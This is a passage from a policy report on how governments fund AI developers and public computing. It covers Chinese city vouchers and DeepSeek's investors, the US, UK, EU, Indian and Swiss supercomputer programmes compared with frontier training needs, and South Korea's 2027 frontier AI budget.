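Some of the other programs subsidize demand. Shanghai's 2025 measures offered 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, 300 million in "model vouchers" for businesses that use another company's model, and 100 million for buying training data (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, 2025). A model voucher covers up to half of a contract, with a limit of 5 million yuan. The business chooses the developer, so officials don't have to judge which one is best. In March 2026 the city put its computing vouchers at 1 billion yuan a year (gmt8press, *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers*, 2026). That equals the 2025 total for all three kinds of voucher, so the computing budget may not have grown.

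Governments are customers too. Shenzhen pays up to 5 million yuan for an AI product that a company builds for one of the city's published needs and that officials actually put to use (Shenzhen government, *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南*, 2025). At the national level, the five-year plan that began in 2026 calls for government purchases of computing services, and the agency that oversees central state-owned companies is pressing them to invest more in computing, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

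### Why cities duplicate one another's support

Local officials gain little from a successful AI company in another province. They want the tax revenue, the jobs and the credit with their superiors, so they make funding conditional on a local presence. Shenzhen's requirement of full-time local staff is typical. Its Longgang district also pays software companies that grow there up to 4 million yuan when their yearly revenue first passes 1 billion yuan (Longgang District government).

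As a result, local governments often copy one another. China Economic Review's *China offers AI 'vouchers' to start-ups*, citing the Financial Times, reported that at least 17 cities had promised computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Cities offered them partly because large technology companies were taking so many of the scarce chips. Zhuhai's draft measures of March 2025 nearly match Shenzhen's terms, with a 50 percent share, 60 percent for some companies and the same 10 million yuan cap. Zhuhai also proposed a total of 500 million yuan, equal to Shenzhen's yearly budget for models, though its economy is about an eighth the size.

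Support can also overlap within a single city. The AI measures in Shenzhen's Longgang district pay up to 30 percent of a computing bill, capped at 6 million yuan. Shenzhen rejects a project only if other public money already covers more than half of its contract, a rule repeated in the bureau's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*. If the district has no rule against combining the subsidies, public money could cover 80 percent of a Longgang start-up's bill.

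Beijing has tried to restrain local governments. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told them not to set up investment funds to attract companies. That July, President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. But Beijing also wants AI used in every part of the economy, so local officials can still justify another voucher program as serving that goal.

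Duplicated support lets more developers compete, because a developer that one city turns down can try the next. It also keeps weak developers going, as cheap entry did in Chinese shipbuilding. It doesn't always spread the money across more developers. Zhipu's three investors, for example, were competing for a share of the same company.

### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls took effect in 2022, and it paid for DeepSeek's research with its own money. There is no public record of a state investment in DeepSeek before January 2025. Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the problem, but the chip embargo was. The state helped indirectly, since Chinese public universities trained most of DeepSeek's researchers.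 DeepSeek may also have received the ordinary tax breaks for high-technology companies, but these would not show whether officials had noticed the company.

Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. Officials had therefore noticed the company a little before most of the world did, probably because of the strong model it had released in December. Liang met Xi the following month.

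In April, Hangzhou released a draft plan in which it promised to share the cost of failed experiments with leading model developers and set a target of two world-class foundation models by the end of 2025. The city arguably already had two, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are both based there.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (AsiaOne, 2026; the headline is in Singapore dollars) describes a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested in a fund that bought a small stake in that round. The filing shows that 2.9 billion yuan bought 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which values the company at 351 billion yuan, or a little over $50 billion. The reported investors included Liang, Tencent, NetEase, JD.com and several funds. Chen, writing in July, named the Chinese state as an investor in DeepSeek, so some of the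 money in those funds was probably public.

A second round, worth about 200 times Shenzhen's annual budget for models, followed in October. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reported that DeepSeek wanted the money mainly for computing power and was building a large data center in Inner Mongolia. According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

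The Chinese state showed little foresight in backing DeepSeek. Its money arrived after the company had proved itself, when Tencent and the battery maker CATL were also eager to invest, so state funding probably added little. Waiting helped the state avoid betting on the wrong company, but a government that backs only proven winners has little influence over which companies get that far.

### Too few chips for so many developers

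Chinese developers share a small supply of computing power. If five of them had evenly split all the chips Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, each would have had about an eighth of OpenAI's computing power.

China's largest sites are also small. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The obstacle is chips, not electricity. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

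State policy makes the shortage worse in the short run by pushing developers toward domestic chips. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in the early stages of construction. Local governments also offer incentives, such as Shanghai's payment of up to 10 percent of the construction cost of computing facilities that use domestic technology. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips for training after repeated technical failures.

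A voucher that halves the rent on chips is worth much less if those chips double the engineering work. For now, the policy raises the fixed cost that the vouchers are meant to lower. In the long run, it could help Chinese developers by creating a chip supply that Washington can't cut off.

### Signs of closer direction in 2026

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalize AI developers because it can already steer them through procurement, data rules, model registration and access to computing power. Seizing a company might also drive away its best researchers. Several events in 2026 suggest that Beijing is tightening its control over developers.

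New rules that took effect on September 15 (New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Bloomberg had already reported that officials were restricting foreign travel by senior AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on September 28 that the spouses and children of some executives now need permission as well. InternetUA also says that Beijing forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, and cites a Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

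| Sign of closer direction | How well documented |
|---|---|
| Exit bans to protect technological security | Well: the government published the rules, though they don't single out AI developers |
| Travel permission for AI executives and relatives | Fairly well: Bloomberg reported it more than once, but from unnamed sources |
| State-backed investors in DeepSeek | Fairly well: The Information obtained details of the October round |
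| Investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot | Thinly: a press report relayed at second hand |
| Pressure on leading developers to merge | Hardly at all: no order or named official has come to light |

None of this amounts to consolidation yet. Travel limits keep researchers in China but don't restrict which company they work for. The limits may reduce the number of Chinese developers in the long run if ambitious founders leave early in their careers, before officials take an interest in them.

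The number of Chinese model developers was still growing in October 2026. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies, including the delivery company Meituan, that have begun building their own models after starting in other parts of the technology industry. Because they have revenue from other businesses, a 10 million yuan voucher is unlikely to have influenced them.

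### State support or private capital

State support may have increased the number of AI developers in China. Local governments in at least 17 cities paid developers' early computing bills, and state-affiliated investors replaced private ones who were leaving the market. The best example is Zhipu, which was losing money quickly and was on an American trade blacklist. Less than a year before it sold shares to the public, state-affiliated investors from three cities covered a good part of a year's losses. Zhipu may well not have survived without this support, although its private backers might have put in more.

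The other reading is that private capital and open-weight release deserve most of the credit. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek, Alibaba paid for its own models and much of Moonshot's early growth, and the newest entrants are spending their own profits. Chinese developers also publish so much that each can skip some of the others' experiments. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, closely follows the published design of DeepSeek's V3. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) likewise attributes the push toward larger models to lower costs and investor enthusiasm.

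The second reading fits the leading developers better. Of the four in the table, only Zhipu plausibly owes its place to public money. The first reading fits the much larger number of small developers, most of which would not count as frontier developers under any reasonable cutoff. A study that compared Zhipu with similar start-ups that no city had funded could narrow the disagreement, but there are very few such start-ups.

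Private money may not be enough to fund the next generation of models. An analyst quoted by Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to grow to between 5 and 8 trillion parameters in 2027, compared with just over 2 trillion for DeepSeek now, and computing bills could rise severalfold. City vouchers would then matter even less, and much more would depend on which developers the national funds choose to back.

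## Public computing programs for researchers and start-ups

Shenzhen's vouchers pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Other governments pay for a supercomputer, or a large block of time on one, and give researchers and small companies free or cheap access. Most of these programs don't favor a single firm, and few are meant to create a frontier developer.

### From application to machine time

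In the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), the state pays for the machines, universities house and run them, and officials decide who may use them. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) sets out the rules for AIRR's larger grants of computing time. Applicants could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, for use over six or 12 months.

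1. A university, company or public body submits a proposal in one of six priority areas, such as medical research, fusion energy or AI for scientific discovery.
2. Applicants review up to five proposals each, from a group that doesn't include their own. Anyone who misses the review deadline is out.
3. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers. They serve the top tier first, then hold a partial lottery in the middle tier until the 8 million available hours run out.
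4. Work can start about five weeks after the application deadline. The government may pause a project if it needs the machine for something urgent.

The budget covers five grants of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. Beginners and small firms also have easier routes, which offer up to 10,000 or 20,000 hours within three months.

Universities pay nothing, but companies must cover part of the project's cost. If a small firm is developing a product, computing can make up at most 45 percent of that cost, so a firm that receives £450,000 worth must spend at least £550,000 of its own. The limit is 70 percent for earlier-stage research. Users of Zenith, a newer machine in Cambridge, are also expected to acknowledge it in their publications, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*.

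### Programs in four jurisdictions

| Program | Who runs the machines | Chips | Public money | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | About 5,000 H100-equivalents at launch | $35 million over five years for its operations center | About 900 teams in two and a half years |
| UK AIRR | Universities | 5,448 from Nvidia and 1,024 from Intel, plus Zenith's AMD chips | About £350 million by 2030 for the first two machines | Over 4,000 in Isambard-AI's first year |
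| EU AI factories | Public supercomputing centers | 19 sites; the largest machine has about 24,000 H100-equivalents | €1.5 billion for the first seven sites | Researchers, small companies, public bodies |
| EU AI gigafactories | Private consortia | None yet; at least 600,000 H100-equivalents planned | About €10 billion, mostly not yet guaranteed | None yet |
| IndiaAI | Private cloud companies | About 38,000 of various kinds | About $1.25 billion for the whole mission, 44 percent of it for computing | Start-ups, universities, public bodies |
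| California's CalCompute | Nobody yet | None | None for machines | None |

The American program is small for a country with so much private computing power. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), but Congress never funded it on that scale. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot in January 2024 with existing federal machines and corporate donations. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now making it permanent (Government Executive, 2026). The $35 million described in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) pays for a portal, training and support, not chips.

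CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the program's initial resources at roughly 5,000 H100s. One of the launch machines, Oak Ridge's Summit, shut down in November 2024. The machines in a later NAIRR Pilot presentation have 1,360 H100-class chips in total, so the program may have shrunk since it began. Donations add only a little computing power. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, which equals 114 chips running for a year. Horizon, a much larger university machine in Texas, should eventually add about 4,000 newer chips.

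Approved cloud companies own the chips in India's program and rent them out at an average of about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour, and the government pays up to 40 percent of the bill. The government also makes unusually large awards. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100 chips for six months, or nearly 18 million chip-hours, which is 13 times the largest British grant. In February 2026, Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch.

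CalCompute, California's public computing cluster, is still only a plan. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, called for a group to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, provided the state budget paid for the work.

### Public machines next to Abilene

The table estimates how long each of these machines would need for a frontier training run. Developers rarely disclose the size of their runs, so the estimates assume one that occupies 200,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 480 million chip-hours. OpenAI had more than eight times that many chips at the end of 2025, so a current run could well be larger. The estimates also assume that each public machine is used only for the training run and is as efficient per chip as a private one.

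| Machine or program | H100-equivalents | Compared with Abilene in April 2026 | Time for one frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR at launch | 5,000 | 1 percent | 11 years |
| UK AIRR, including Zenith | 11,000 | 2 percent | 5 years |
| JUPITER, the EU's largest machine | 24,000 | 5 percent | 2.3 years |
| IndiaAI | 38,000 | 8 percent | 1.4 years |
| All seven EU gigafactories at full size | 600,000 | 120 percent | 33 days |
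| OpenAI's Abilene site, April 2026 | 500,000 | 100 percent | 40 days |

The Indian figure counts every chip as an H100, although some are weaker and others stronger. The British figure relies on a promised sixfold increase at Cambridge for £36 million, described in the University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*.

However, nobody gets a whole machine. A typical mid-sized British grant has been about 100,000 hours over six months. Researchers who kept renewing one would need 2,400 years to match the frontier run, or 343 years with the largest grant, which is 1.4 million hours over a year. Even Sarvam, with its 4,096 chips, would need 13 years.

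Britain plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Twenty times the capacity of the two machines AIRR had in 2025 would be about 126,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what the Abilene data center alone had in April 2026.

### Europe's gigafactories

Only the EU's gigafactories would approach private scale, but they are much less public, because a consortium of companies finances, builds and runs each site. The EU and member states promise to buy computing time for five years once a site opens, so the consortium can show lenders a guaranteed income. *Tender Specifications* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, limits the EU's contribution to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. Member states must contribute at least as much as the EU.

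| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 each | 40,000 each |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 each | 100,000 each |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Later EU money, if the next budget provides it | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |

The guaranteed public money buys a fairly small share of a site's computing time. Suppose a large site receives the full €400 million for its opening phase from the EU and member states over five years, and charges €2 per H100-hour. The public share is then 40 million hours a year, equal to about 4,600 chips running continuously, or 11 percent of the site's minimum capacity. At that rate, it would take 12 years of public time to equal one frontier training run. About 40 percent of that time would go to ready-made AI services for public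 offices and small businesses, leaving even less for training. When a public user wants to train a very big model, the operator has to try to provide one large block of chips, but only "on a best-efforts basis."

The tender lets large foreign cloud companies be anchor customers for the other 89 percent, and it exempts the services they run there from its sovereignty conditions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that these are the companies Europe wants to depend on less. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI association, had asked the EU to reject consortia that such companies dominate. The rules do require an EU-controlled company to lead each consortium, and bidders must plan to widen their customer base over time. But EU control of a data center doesn't determine which customers can afford to use it. If American developers are the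 main tenants, European taxpayers will have reduced the risk of building data centers for the incumbents.

The first site will probably start work in 2028, since winners have up to 18 months after signing to open. Bids for the large sites were due on December 3, 2026, and EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 because some governments still had to approve their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes one group of bidders, which includes Nokia, the telecom company Telia and Nscale, the British company from the Stargate projects in Norway and the UK.

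### Apertus, a model from a public machine

Switzerland has gone further than most countries in using a public supercomputer to train a general-purpose model. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model, Apertus, in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on Alps, a machine in Lugano that cost about 100 million francs and has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's.

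The larger version used up to 4,096 of those chips at a time and about 6 million chip-hours in total. Renting them at $2.50 an hour would have cost about $15 million. The wider Swiss AI Initiative, which also pays for other research, received 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028 on top of its computing time. These amounts are tiny by industry standards, and the frontier run assumed above is 80 times as large. But even the largest British grant would cover less than a quarter of Apertus's training, which would take the whole of Isambard-AI about 46 days.

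Apertus is much more open than most models described as open. Mistral publishes its models' weights, but the Swiss team behind Apertus also released its training code, the means to reconstruct its training data, and versions of the model saved during training. Researchers can therefore check whether a test question was in the training data, or trace when an unwanted behavior appeared. The team excluded text from websites that had opted out of collection by AI companies, including pages collected in earlier years. About 40 percent of the training text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

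On tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, but it was weaker in mathematics and programming. Llama 3.1 was already 14 months old and had not led the field even when it was released in July 2024. A public laboratory with a good machine had achieved a respectable result for the money, but it had not made Switzerland home to a frontier developer.

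More chips would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Tan and colleagues argue that national laboratories also lack risk capital and people who can turn a model into a product, and that these laboratories worry more than companies do about legal trouble such as copyright claims. Tan and colleagues credit Swiss AI with "a bit of traction" in the public sector, but think most publicly funded models go unused.

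### More researchers or more developers

Public computing has done far more to widen research than to increase the number of AI developers. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports about 1,000 projects in Isambard-AI's first year, including work on dementia, air pollution and illness in cows. Some built language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. According to the university's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, nobody could train a large language model from scratch in the UK before the machine opened. That is plausible for universities but probably not true of DeepMind.

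Even small grants help safety research because much of it studies existing models. With 50,000 GPU-hours, a team could run an open 70-billion-weight model on eight chips for 260 days, which is plenty of time to test whether safety training survives further training or to examine which internal calculations produce a dangerous answer. Whether grants support such work depends on the program. NAIRR lists interpretability, security and trust among its goals. AI safety was not among the six priority areas in the British open access call, although the UK AI Security Institute has its own access to public machines.

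Public supercomputers can still help a start-up early on. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU supercomputer in Italy, for computing resources. That model had only 7 billion weights, and Mistral soon needed far more chips than a research center could spare. The Finnish company Silo also used public supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it. Tan and colleagues cite the sale as a case of foreign buyers capturing the value of a public subsidy.

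Britain now uses the Isambard-AI supercomputer both for research and to support companies it has chosen to back. Companies backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is a sixth of the time used to train the larger Apertus model, so it suits a company that adapts models or builds small ones. Every call for time on the machine has drawn more applicants than it could serve, and each start-up that receives the maximum uses as much time as ten mid-sized research projects.

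### The Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department mixes research and industrial aims on a much larger scale. President Trump created its Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

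Nvidia and Oracle plan to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. If each chip counts as 2.3 H100s, Solstice would have about 230,000 H100-equivalents, nearly ten times as many as JUPITER. AMD is supplying two machines to Oak Ridge in a partnership worth about $1 billion. An Energy Department official told Reuters in October 2025 that the companies in the AMD deal would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

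This arrangement gets scientists large machines much sooner than an ordinary federal purchase would. It also restricts who can take part, because a start-up can't supply a supercomputer to Argonne, although it can apply for hours on Isambard-AI with a good proposal. The partners gain things that are hard to buy, such as expert users who notice subtle errors, problems that don't appear on the internet, and experience with the laboratories' security rules.

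The department's agreements favor incumbents as a group, much as the Pentagon's 2025 awards did. They include direct rivals, so none of them becomes the national champion, and AMD gets a chance to prove its chips against Nvidia's. The computing power is a minor benefit to a company like OpenAI, which already had about seven times as much as Solstice would provide. The incumbents' head start inside the laboratories could be a real barrier for a newcomer that wants to sell AI to scientists. The department could lower that barrier by letting outside developers test their models on the same problems and data.

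NAIRR might also open the laboratories' work to others. Ashley Atkins, a deputy director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, told Bruch that the new operations center would give the wider research community a way to take part in the mission. But the operations center has only $7 million a year.

### A counterweight, and its limits

Supporters of public computing want some people outside the large companies to be able to study and build AI. CSET notes that public resources can support research that companies neglect. Independence is part of the appeal, since a researcher who relies on an AI company for computing time may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about its models. NAIRR only partly solves this problem. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and donors can withdraw, whereas a state-controlled machine doesn't depend on their goodwill.

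Critics object that the money ends up with the same chip supplier, which is largely true of Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER, since all three run on Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, expects the gigafactories to use American chips as well. But Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips provided less than 0.03 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so purchases of this size hardly strengthen Nvidia. Public buyers can also support Nvidia's competitors more easily than AI developers racing one another can. Cambridge bought from Intel and then AMD. Its guide to Zenith says that programs written for Nvidia chips in PyTorch, the standard AI software, generally run there unchanged. Britain will reserve £150 million of a planned £750 million machine for novel chips, and another £250 million for specialized hardware, according to the *Expression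 of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, the technology ministry.

The objection that public computers age quickly is harder to answer. Isambard-AI had the same number of chips in June 2026 as when it opened, while the world's AI computing power more than doubled between the end of 2025 and July 2026. A government that buys one big machine every five years will spend most of that time far behind. It can instead add chips in stages, as Britain plans to do in 2028 and 2029, or rent them, as India does. The EU's tender requires that the price per unit of performance not rise when a gigafactory expands, though that price could still end up above a falling market price. Old chips remain useful for teaching and for studying smaller models, so aging hurts a frontier program much more than a research program.

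Grants are too small and too divided for frontier development, as critics complain, but mostly not for research. Splitting 8 million hours among dozens of teams lets them try many ideas, and even all 8 million hours would not be enough for one team to reach the frontier. Tan and colleagues conclude that a $500 million public data center cannot compete with the leading laboratories, and that middle-sized countries should pool their efforts in one company, starting with about four laboratories. Pooling would help, but not enough by itself. The American, British and Indian programs, together with JUPITER and Alps, have about 89,000 H100-equivalents. Even if their governments stopped all other work on those machines, the assumed frontier run would take seven and a half months, more than twice as long as it would take the developer.

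## Whether backing a champion prompts other states to fund their own

A government that backs one AI developer may prompt other governments to fund their own. In strategic trade theory, each state subsidizes its own firm because a foreign competitor might otherwise take that firm's profits. Governments have a further reason to subsidize AI, since a country without its own developer could lose access to models that its banks, hospitals and armed forces rely on. If enough states respond by funding developers, backing a champion could increase the number of frontier developers worldwide, even if it drives a domestic rival out of the market.

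### Four links in the chain

The argument works only if four things happen in order: state A backs a firm; state B expects to lose income, access or security as a result; B then funds a developer; and that developer reaches the frontier.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A backs a firm | Money, chips or guarantees the firm could not have found elsewhere | Growth on private capital |
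| B expects a loss | Official reasons that name A's policy or A's firms | Reasons that would hold whatever A did |
| B funds a developer | A new or much larger budget after A's move | A plan already under way |
| The developer reaches the frontier | Independent test scores close to the best | Weak models, or a switch to reselling foreign ones |

The number of new national programs is a poor guide to the number of frontier developers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten states watch state A back its champion. Each has a 50 percent chance of expecting a serious loss, and each state that expects one has a 40 percent chance of funding a developer it would not otherwise have funded. On average, that makes two new developers. If each has a 10 percent chance of reaching the frontier, the average gain is 0.2 frontier developers. The two developers would each need a 50 percent chance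 to replace, on average, one rival that A's support drove out.

### Telling the triggers apart

What a government buys should depend on what it fears. A state worried about foreign subsidies would complain of lost sales and back a firm that can export. A state facing export controls on chips has a reason to stockpile hardware or develop its own, as China is doing. If foreign companies or governments withhold their strongest models, a state soon needs a strong model of its own. Surveillance and sudden cutoffs are cheaper to guard against, because an open-weight model on a domestic server sends no data abroad and nobody abroad can switch it off. A state that mainly wants prestige would announce a target world ranking.

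Several governments acted before President Trump presented Stargate on January 21, 2025, so their actions cannot be responses to it. The United Arab Emirates released its first Falcon model in 2023. Japan and India started their programs in early 2024, and Canada promised the developer Cohere up to C$240 million that December. A British government plan of January 13, 2025, called for a new unit to create national champions in AI. ChatGPT, which a private company released in November 2022, is a more likely common cause.

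The EU's gigafactories fit the claim better. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced them at a Paris summit on February 11, 2025, three weeks after Stargate was announced. But Stargate had no federal money, so if Europe was reacting, it was mostly to what American companies planned to spend.

### South Korea's frontier program

South Korea's new program is a better test because it is recent, large and aimed at a single national effort. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (Seo, 2026) breaks down the 2027 budget. It provides 3.85 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of high-quality data, and 25 billion won for a talent program. The total is 4.675 trillion won, which is probably why some reports give 4.6 trillion and others 4.7. The chip budget works out to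 385 million won ($285,000) per chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and a place to run them.

The money buys equity, so the public can share in any profits, and private investors must match it. Parliament passed the budget on December 2 (Kim, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The science ministry planned to invite applications immediately and choose a recipient around February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). Work should start in March.

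The ministry first considered giving the program to the two winners of its elimination contest. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (Seo, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that giving the winners about ten times as many chips as the contest provides would have looked like favoritism, so the ministry chose an open call, and shares instead of grants. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, still objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, 5 trillion of it public, could gain monopoly privileges, and worried that the government would press firms to supply the other 11 trillion. In responding to concentration abroad, South Korea may end up concentrating its own AI industry.

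### Mythos, the June restrictions and full tax coffers

Officials have been unusually open about what changed their minds. Nam reported that vice minister Ryu Je-myung said both the government and Korean companies believed competition had entered a new phase since Claude Mythos was previewed in April 2026. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic at first offered it only to selected organizations. According to Lee's October cover story for The Korea Times, Bae also cited cybersecurity threats, along with problems that AI could not previously solve.

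| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Korea launches its elimination contest |
| April 2026 | Anthropic previews Claude Mythos |
| May 29 | The ministry sends a draft budget to the finance authorities, according to Park Jeong-ha |
| June | Washington restricts foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models |
| July 16 | Bae announces a Korean cybersecurity model |
| September 1 | The cabinet approves a budget that includes the frontier program |

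If the May draft already included the frontier program, the June restrictions can't have prompted it. Bae offered to let lawmakers read the draft, but the finance authorities oppose releasing it, so the public doesn't know whether it included the program or how large the program was. Bae testified that he had proposed the program himself and then discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities (Seo, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). Dated minutes would help establish when those discussions took place, but he said the ministry had not kept minutes of every meeting.

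The June restrictions are easier to connect with the cybersecurity model. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that Bae announced it after Washington restricted several models, including Mythos 5. Bae wanted it ready by the end of the year, and the plan was to train existing Korean models further on security data, as a government would if it needed a substitute quickly.

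Korea also had the money. It was already spending on AI before Mythos, and in 2026 tax revenue surged with the boom in chip exports. President Lee Jae-myung's budget speech, described in Stan (2026), *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, projected a fall in the deficit from 3.9 percent of GDP to 0.1 percent. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory in AI data centers, so American spending on AI has helped raise the revenue that will now fund a competitor. A state can respond in this way without fearing the United States. Prestige also played some part, since Lee called a Korean model a national strategic asset and wanted world-leading performance from it.

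Mythos probably changed the scale of Korea's effort more than the decision to have one. Korea was already funding several developers before April, with about 1,000 chips each, and afterward planned to put 10,000 into a single program. This was reactive entry, because Korea was responding to a foreign firm and probably to a foreign government's restrictions. But it was not responding to a subsidized champion, since the US Defense Department was removing Anthropic's products from its offices when the company previewed Mythos.

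Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, expect more countries to face the same choice. They point to the temporary American ban on one Anthropic model and the delays to two of OpenAI's, and think it plausible that both companies will eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models. They argue that open-weight models don't fully solve the problem, because developers can tighten the licenses or stop publishing new models. Moonshot, for example, required hosting companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue to negotiate separately. If developers stopped publishing, a country that had relied on open-weight models could keep the ones it had downloaded but would gradually fall behind.

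If restricted access is the stronger trigger, Washington could probably discourage more new developers by guaranteeing its allies access than by ending its help for data centers. But the guarantee would have to be credible, and the June order made that harder.

### How far 16 trillion won would go

The program is a big step up for Korea but small by American standards. The table gives ranges because a Rubin chip is equivalent to roughly four to nine H100s by Nvidia's published speeds, depending on the number format. The third row assumes that Korea raises the full 16 trillion won ($11.8 billion) and spends it in the same proportions as the public money.

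| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Korea's three contest teams together, late 2026 | 7,000 |
| Frontier program, public money only | 40,000 to 90,000 |
| Frontier program, with private money | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| One of five equal Chinese developers, end of 2025 | 200,000 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |

A frontier training run of 480 million H100-hours, the size assumed for the public supercomputers, would take seven to 16 months on Korea's publicly funded chips, or two to five months with the private money included. So Korea could train one very large model, but it would have little computing power left for the experiments that take up most of a leading developer's research computing. OpenAI's capacity will also have grown severalfold by the time the Korean chips arrive. The whole 16 trillion won is less than OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in three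 months of 2026.

In an interview published as Ahn (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies. The goal is a model close to China's best open ones, which he thinks would solve many problems. Judging by the table, this seems within reach if the private funding arrives. Whether such a model would make the recipient a frontier developer depends on where the cutoff for "frontier" is set. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has urged the government to say exactly what it wants to achieve.

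Independent scores give some reason for optimism. Motif outscored every other Korean contestant on the Artificial Analysis index, using about 1,000 government chips and its own resources. Kan and colleagues conclude that a decent model may cost less to train from scratch than most people think, even though they call the contest's budget of about $350 million a rounding error next to American spending. Motif's score is weaker evidence of what it costs to close the remaining gap with the leading models, where a developer can no longer learn as much from others' published work.

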